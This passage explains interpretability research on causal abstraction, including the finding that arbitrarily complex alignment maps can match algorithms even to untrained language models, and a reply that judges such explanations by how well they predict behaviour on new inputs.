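Méloux and colleagues matched algorithms to individual neurons or groups of them. Many researchers allow combinations of neurons, since trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons. They learn an *alignment map*, which converts a layer's activity into new variables and back. They then swap one of these variables between two runs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

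Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Under fairly mild conditions, a perfect map exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for it. The main conditions are that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still produce every possible output. A complex enough map can compute the algorithm's variables from the network's activity and select activity that leads to the required output, so the test can credit the network with computation that the map performs.

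Their experiments confirmed that such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, a language model reads a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested uses one variable, the order of the names. With complex maps, they matched it perfectly to language models with random, untrained weights, which can't do the task. Simple linear maps, which just rotate the activity, came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and the match improved roughly as the model got better at the task.

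This suggests limiting the test to linear maps, but networks don't always represent variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They did find a practical warning sign, which was that the complex map failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) bases a reply on that failure. It accepts that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, because the map gives control over the network's output. But it denies that every such match is a good explanation. Besides explaining the runs they have already seen, people usually also want to know what the system will do with new inputs or after more training, and a contrived map doesn't help predict either.

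One of its examples is a child who can tell whether two pairs of things show the same relation, such as two matching shapes and two matching faces. If the explanation is that the child compares the things in each pair and then compares the results, the child should also succeed with arrows pointing up or down. If the child fails with arrows, that explanation was wrong or too broad, however well it fitted the shapes and faces. The reply also cites evidence that variables found with linear maps help to predict how language models behave on altered versions of a task.

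Testing explanations by their predictions rules out many of them, though two may still predict equally well on everything anyone has tried. It also makes claims about controllers testable. Someone who claims that HRM's slow module plans routes through mazes could fit a map between the module's states and routes on one set of mazes, freeze it, and use it to change the planned route in mazes of an unfamiliar shape. If the model then follows the new route, the claim has passed a test that maps fitted to untrained networks would very probably fail.
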